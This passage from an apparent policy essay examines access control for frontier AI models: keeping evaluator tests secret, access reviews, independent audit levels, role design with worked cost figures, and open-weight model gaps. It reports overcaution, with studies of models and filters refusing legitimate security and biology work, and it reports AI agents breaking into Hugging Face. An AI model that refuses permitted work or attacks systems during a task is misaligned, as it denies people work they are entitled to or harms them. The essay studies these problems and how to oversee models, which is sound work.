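Because of this concern, ARC-AGI's creators ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions from their reasoning test and kept the fully private set off the company's interface. Someone who knows a test's method can spoil it without seeing the questions. Volkswagen's engineers knew the conditions of the official emissions test in detail, and wrote software that recognised them and changed how the car ran.

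The two main objections to hiding the tests are that outsiders can't judge the quality of an evaluation they can't see, and that a company that knows the method can help improve it. Anthropic said after one early evaluation that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could check the evaluators' quality, and that the company could give them more information about the model instead of reading their tests. The second answer is convincing for a test that evaluators plan to reuse, because a leak would spoil every later result. For a one-off attempt to break a filter, the company's help is probably more useful than secrecy.

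Complete secrecy would also be dangerous, because evaluators use models with few safeguards, and some of those models attacked real systems in the summer of 2026. The company could log the time, account, model version, tools and network connections of each test, along with fingerprints of the text. A neutral third party could hold the text itself and open it only after an incident. The model still has to process Chen's questions in readable form, so this arrangement keeps the company from storing them only if it runs its servers honestly.

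Secure hardware could remove some of that dependence. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in sealed areas of a chip that protect both the company and the evaluator, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. It also recommends that companies promise not to view, store or train on evaluators' material without consent. Evaluators can check the training part of this promise by adding a unique string of text to their questions and later testing whether a new model has learned it.

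### Reviewing who holds which role

An access review begins with a list of every person, API key, agent and other program that holds a role, along with the permissions each role grants. Someone who knows the work then decides whether each holder should keep each role. The reviewer needs to see all of a person's roles at once, because two roles that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

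The access log can shorten the work. If perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds and used(u) is the set that u has used in the past 90 days, the reviewer should look first at

perms(u) \ used(u)

which contains the permissions that u holds but hasn't used. Dita holds p1, p3 and p4. If she has used only p1 and p3, her access to the helpful-only model is the first thing to question. Some permissions are meant for emergencies, such as restoring an old filter setting, so a long period without use isn't proof that a person doesn't need them.

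A manager who has to confirm 400 user-role pairs in an afternoon will probably approve them all. It is better to hold monthly reviews for the few people who can change filters or read weights, and to review ordinary roles once or twice a year. The reviewer shouldn't be one of the people under review.

### What independent auditors could establish

The company carries out its own access reviews, and outsiders have no way to tell how carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of independent audit:

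| Level | Duration | Access to records | What auditors could find | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | the company's statements and some internal documents | obvious gaps between policy and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | at least several months | samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews | carelessness, and rules that staff don't follow | $1 million or more |
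| AAL-3, high | several years | detailed logs, continuous monitoring, any process | most deliberate concealment | several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs across all systems, surprise inspections | planned and well-funded deception | several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026 but might become so during 2027 if investment began soon. The costs are loose estimates. Several co-authors work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already test models and could be paid to do such audits.

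An AAL-2 audit that samples the log can catch carelessness but is unlikely to catch a careful fraud. Suppose an auditor picks 60 grants of privileged access at random and asks for the approval behind each. If 5% of all grants have no approval, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If only one grant in 1,000 is improper, the chance is about 6%. To find a single hidden grant reliably, the auditor needs the whole log and some assurance that it is complete.

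An audit can also miss weak controls or go out of date. A company may have strict controls on its public model but weak ones on an internal version with wider permissions, or it may relax a filter the week after the auditors leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors look at the whole company and that certificates lapse when something material changes. Auditors could check rules and culture thoroughly once or twice a year, while automated systems continuously monitor filter settings and other parts that change quickly.

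Even the model version in a log entry is only as reliable as the server that wrote it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company publishes a fingerprint of the model it claims to serve and commits to a record of the model's internal scores for each answer. Auditors pose as ordinary customers, receive an answer, then reveal themselves and demand proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. This could help confirm that the public gets the version Chen tested.

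The standard the auditors apply also matters. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance, which means following the company's own rules, from adequacy, which means the rules are good enough. A company whose rules let every engineer read the weights can comply fully and still be unsafe. Compliance reviews are still useful, because staff tend to follow rules more closely when they expect a check, and may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from their managers. By May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

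Auditors who read sensitive logs become privileged users. Homewood and colleagues recommend recording which files each reviewer opens, and cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an auditor's payment shouldn't depend on the result, and that companies ideally shouldn't choose or pay their own auditors.

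### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for the records. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the article would apply to a bank's system for judging loan applicants, but it wouldn't by itself require a model developer to record that Dita opened the helpful-only model. The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

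Some existing duties concern content rather than access. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention. NIST's rules on protecting logs bind some American government contractors, but only for systems that handle certain sensitive information. For most requests to a model, the developer's own policies and contracts therefore appear to determine what it records about the caller's access.

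Privacy law can require deleting entries from a log that nobody is supposed to alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest destroying the encryption keys for a batch of entries, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain of fingerprints intact. Whether this satisfies the EU's data protection law depends partly on whether the remaining details, such as times and account numbers, still identify a person.

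## How finely should roles be divided?

If an access review finds that most people in a role don't use one of its permissions, the role is too broad and the company has to split it. But a role can also be too narrow for people to do their work, and every extra role needs its own rules, vetting and upkeep.

According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a service that treats all users alike makes two errors. It refuses honest people, and it answers attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. Dividing users into roles should reduce both errors, and a simple count shows by how much.

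Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 640 need dual-use analysis, such as studying malware. Forty of those 640 also need live offensive testing, which means attacking a running system with its owner's consent. An unneeded grant is a permission that someone holds but doesn't need, and an unmet need is a permission that someone needs but doesn't hold.

| Roles | Unneeded grants | Unmet needs |
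|---|---|---|
| One, with neither permission | 0 | 680 |
| One, with both permissions | 19,320 | 0 |
| Two, the upper with analysis only | 0 | 40 |
| Two, the upper with both permissions | 600 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

If everyone shares one role with neither permission, 640 people lack the analysis access they need and 40 lack live testing, for a total of 680 unmet needs. If that role has both permissions, 9,360 people hold analysis and 9,960 hold live testing without needing them, for a total of 19,320 unneeded grants. Adding an upper role and limiting both permissions to it removes 97% of those grants, and a third role with analysis only removes the other 600. A fourth role can help only if the company has reason to divide one of the two permissions further.

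### When another role stops paying

The table assumes that everyone gets the right role. Suppose instead that 200 people with no need also apply, all for the most powerful role, and that reviewers decide 5% of all applications wrongly. They refuse 30 of the 600 analysts and 2 of the 40 testers, which leaves 34 needs unmet. They also admit 10 of the 200, who then hold 20 unneeded grants. Three roles therefore produce 54 errors instead of none. Two roles would produce 624, because reviewers would make the same mistakes and the 570 analysts who pass would also get live testing they don't need. The third role is therefore still a large improvement.

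Each new boundary also costs money and causes mistakes of its own. Another role pays for itself if

G · h > F + N · (v + e · b)

where

- G is the number of unneeded grants it removes
- h is the expected harm from one such grant in a year
- F is the yearly upkeep of the role
- N is the number of people the company has to check for it
- v is the cost of one check
- e is the share of those people it wrongly blocks
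- b is the cost of blocking one of them for a year

Suppose upkeep costs $60,000, a check costs $500, and the company wrongly blocks 5% of people at a cost of $10,000 each. The term in brackets is then $1,000.

A fourth role could cover tests of critical systems such as power grids. If only 10 of the 40 testers need this permission, the role removes 30 unneeded grants and costs $70,000 a year. It is worth the money if each of those grants would cause more than about $2,300 of expected harm a year. If one holder in 1,000 misuses the permission each year, the average misuse would have to cause more than about $2.3 million of harm, which an attack on a power grid easily could.

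Another option is to split the analysts into 300 who study malware and 300 who check patches. This removes 600 unneeded grants but costs $660,000, because the company has to sort 600 people. For the split to be worthwhile, the average misuse would have to cost more than $1.1 million. That seems unlikely, because a dishonest malware analyst gains little from also being able to check patches. The split is therefore a worse choice than the power-grid role, even though it removes twenty times as many unneeded grants.

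The dollar amounts are invented, and a real company would have to guess most of its own. But the calculation suggests drawing a boundary where the possible harm rises sharply and few people need to cross it. Anthropic's three tiers for security work are divided at roughly such points.

### Role explosion

Ordinary companies have divided roles for decades and often end up with a great many. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes the system at Dresdner Bank, where each role combined an official position with a job function. With 65 positions and 368 functions, the bank could have had 23,920 roles. It used about 1,300 for 40,000 users, or about one for every 31 people.

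The bank's personnel database updated the access system every night, so employees who left lost their roles automatically. This didn't work for the hundreds of consultants, temporary staff and freelancers working there at any time, because they weren't in the database. The access system's administrators opened accounts for them and assigned applications to those accounts directly, which broke the bank's own separation of duties. A model developer's vetted users and evaluators are outsiders in the same sense. No personnel database records when they change jobs, so their roles need end dates.

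Franqueira and Wieringa (2012), in *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect*, explain that outsiders fit badly into roles because the organisation can't see their responsibilities or qualifications. It therefore either creates almost one role per outsider or puts them in an average role that grants too much access. Among employees, roles multiply because people with the same job need different permissions. A bank teller on probation, for example, can do less than other tellers. In extreme cases an organisation has more roles than users.

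They also point out that roles save work only if the roles are stable and the changes are mostly in who holds them. That condition fits language models poorly in 2026, when OpenAI was deciding separately for each new model what its tiers would unlock. Each such decision has to be made for every role, so the upkeep grows in proportion to the number of roles.

A company can also derive roles from the permissions people already hold, a method called role mining. A program takes a table of users and their permissions and searches for a small set of roles that reproduces it. In the worked case, the table has 10,000 rows but only three distinct sets of permissions, so the program would find three roles.

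If the company allows only two roles and one role per person, some people will have too many permissions or too few. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) distinguishes security-aware mining, which adds no permissions, from availability-aware mining, which takes none away. Here, security-aware mining would leave the 40 testers without live testing, while availability-aware mining would extend it to 600 analysts.

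Neither version can determine whether anyone needs the permissions in the table. If Dita still holds a tester role from her old job, the program will reproduce it. *PRISM* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents and adds that a new agent has no past permissions to mine. The company also wanted to learn how many roles it should have, but somebody has to give the program that number.

There may be no single right answer for agents, because an agent can sometimes do a task with either of two sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such a choice in about 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, an interface programs use to reach data in Microsoft's office products, and in 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Risk ratings often fail to settle the choice. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that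 reaches 11 endpoints (addresses a program can call) and one that reaches 355. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Few roles, narrowed for each job

Roles multiply fastest when they contain things that change often, such as the client and the date. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, propose basing roles on stable facts and leaving the rest to rules that can only take permissions away. If P is the set of permissions in a user's active roles and R is the set that the rules currently allow, the user gets

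P ∩ R

A system with ten yes-or-no attributes could need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles. If four of the attributes are stable and six change, using roles for the stable ones and rules for the changing ones requires at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. An auditor can still determine the maximum permissions any user could have by reading only the roles.

Suppose Boris works at a firm that has approval for live testing, and he tests five clients a year for two weeks each. With the role alone, he could attack any address on any day. If each grant names a target and an end date, he can attack only one client at a time, on 70 days a year. Someone who stole his account on a random day would have about an 80% chance of finding the permission switched off. The company would get this protection without creating another role.

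The service can enforce such limits only on things it can check. It can stop an agent from contacting an address outside the contract. But it cannot verify Boris's stated purpose, and once he has the text of an exploit, he can use it on any server with the same flaw. Limits on targets and dates therefore control the use of tools much better than the use of answers. Someone must also enter and verify every contract, which is manageable for 40 testers but probably not for 600 analysts.

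Improving the filter that everyone faces would also keep the number of roles down. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) would judge each request by five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make similar requests. A filter that did this well would let many of the 640 work from ordinary accounts, but it couldn't distinguish the 40 testers from criminals who want the same exploit.

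### How often do safeguards block legitimate work?

The number of people who need a special role depends on how often the ordinary safeguards block honest work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a college competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

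Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers rewrote these requests without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. Assigning roles in the company's records avoids this problem, because the user doesn't have to claim authorisation in the request.

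These figures have some weaknesses. The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as refusal. Judging from the overall rates, only about 6% of the requests mentioned authorisation, so the comparison depends on roughly 140 requests.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A vetted role would have helped only if Hugging Face had already held it, since even Anthropic's fastest tier aims for a decision in two days. Companies that expect to need such a role in an emergency should therefore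 be able to get it in advance and leave it inactive until it is needed.

*Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises interviews by the news site TechCrunch with security researchers, some of whom said that even after vetting, the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group said such refusals matter to defenders because it is hard to know whether a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Other researchers weren't much affected because they used AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code. These individual accounts can't show how common the problem is.

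*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested biology more systematically, using 47 sets of three requests about designing proteins. Each set involved the same kind of work on a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target, such as a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models in May 2026, refusal rates on identical requests ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Whether a biologist's request is refused can therefore depend more on the choice of provider than on the content of the request.

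A model that refused many requests wasn't necessarily good at telling dual-use requests from harmless ones. The researchers measured this ability with Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of each has a J of zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

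The measure counts refusing a dual-use request as correct, which may be right for a stranger. But a laboratory developing a treatment for a toxin has good reason to design a protein that binds to the toxin, so refusing a vetted user there would be a mistake. A company with several roles therefore needs a separate score for each.

Another test hints at which safeguard to change. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measures refusals on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Sixteen combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often. The refusals seemed to depend on wording, because the routine tasks used terms such as "pathogen" and the hazardous ones avoided them.

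Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%. Relaxing the filter for vetted biologists could therefore restore much of their work, although the model might refuse some of the tasks that the filter had blocked. But in OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, removing the filter made almost no difference. A role that only changes filter settings may therefore be enough in some fields but have little effect in others.

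None of these tests covers outside evaluators. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that limiting access to biological models may also make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do. It is unclear how often this has stopped an evaluation. The available completion rates for vetted users come from OpenAI, which also chose the requests.

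### Who gets left out

Every boundary between roles gives the model developer another decision about who may compete with whom. When OpenAI widened its cyber programme in April 2026, its cyber researcher Fouad Matin said, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI still decides who qualifies, so it can't entirely avoid picking winners and losers. It can limit its discretion by publishing criteria, explaining refusals and letting somebody outside the company hear appeals.

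Adding a role can make a scheme fairer. If a scheme has only one upper role, the entry requirements must be strict enough for live testing, and all 600 analysts have to meet them. A separate role for analysis can admit people on much weaker evidence. Small firms and independent researchers benefit most because they have fewer certificates to show.

Applying for access is also a greater burden for people who work alone. If an application takes 40 hours, a team of 75 spends about half an hour per person, while someone working alone spends a full week. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one academic biologist complained about blocks on ordinary genomics and teaching. OpenAI's access programmes for biology accept only organisations, so the biologist can't solve this alone. A university could vouch for a project, and OpenAI could grant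 one permission until the project ends. This would require less evidence than a permanent role, and a wrong decision would leave less access in place.

Better roles can't remove the legal barrier that foreign researchers face. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, whatever their qualifications. The following month, RUSI asked in *AI cyber tools’ exploding costs and guardrails leave European companies ‘bewildered’* (2026) whether the emerging American export controls would lead to even more gradual releases. A company could leave nationality out of its own criteria, but it would still have to obey such an order.

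### What if people can download a similar model?

Someone the company turns away can instead use a model with downloadable weights, where no role applies. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, argues in Antipov's article that American restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models. Some specialists would use local models even without restrictions. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his colleagues prefer to search for flaws on their own machines, because details of an unknown flaw can be worth millions and they don't want to send them to another company.

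The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the downloadable models are. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, which require many successive steps, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers asked again. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

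How far downloadable models seem to lag also depends on the tests. Across 17 benchmarks of various abilities, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. In August, for example, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI still placed GLM-5.3 half a year behind.

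A model can be half a year behind and still be dangerous. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. An attacker with that much money doesn't need Boris's role for this kind of work.

The main reply, which Anthropic gave for Glasswing, is that a delay gives defenders time. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and vetted defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. They will have repaired about 680 after seven months, or about 480 after four. A shorter gap therefore makes the delay less valuable, but the delay still helps.

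The delay helps only if defenders can use the model in the meantime. If strict vetting halves the rate of repair to 7.5% a month, defenders repair about 420 flaws in seven months, fewer than the 480 they would have repaired in four months with wider access. A company that justifies its roles by the need to protect defenders therefore has to admit those defenders quickly.

Hosting a model also gives the developer records of its use. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model its attackers had used. Four days later, OpenAI was able to connect the break-in to its own models because they ran on systems it controlled. A developer would have had no such records for a downloaded copy running on a private machine.

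Records don't show what people intend. Anthropic blocked a group of researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, but Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company doesn't know whether they were trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The researchers could also continue with a downloadable model, in which case the ban would leave them with a less capable model and perhaps delay them by several months.

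A model developer should consider these alternatives when deciding whether a role is worthwhile. In the formula above, h should include only the harm that a grant adds to what the person could already do with a downloadable model. That amount shrinks as downloadable models improve, so a boundary that was worthwhile in April may no longer be in October. The company can test the best downloadable model on the work that each role unlocks. If that model does the work about as well, the company can open the permission to more people, unless traceability alone justifies the vetting. AISI's and Epoch AI's hacking results don't show how well downloadable models do in biology, so the company should test biology separately before relaxing any limits on it.
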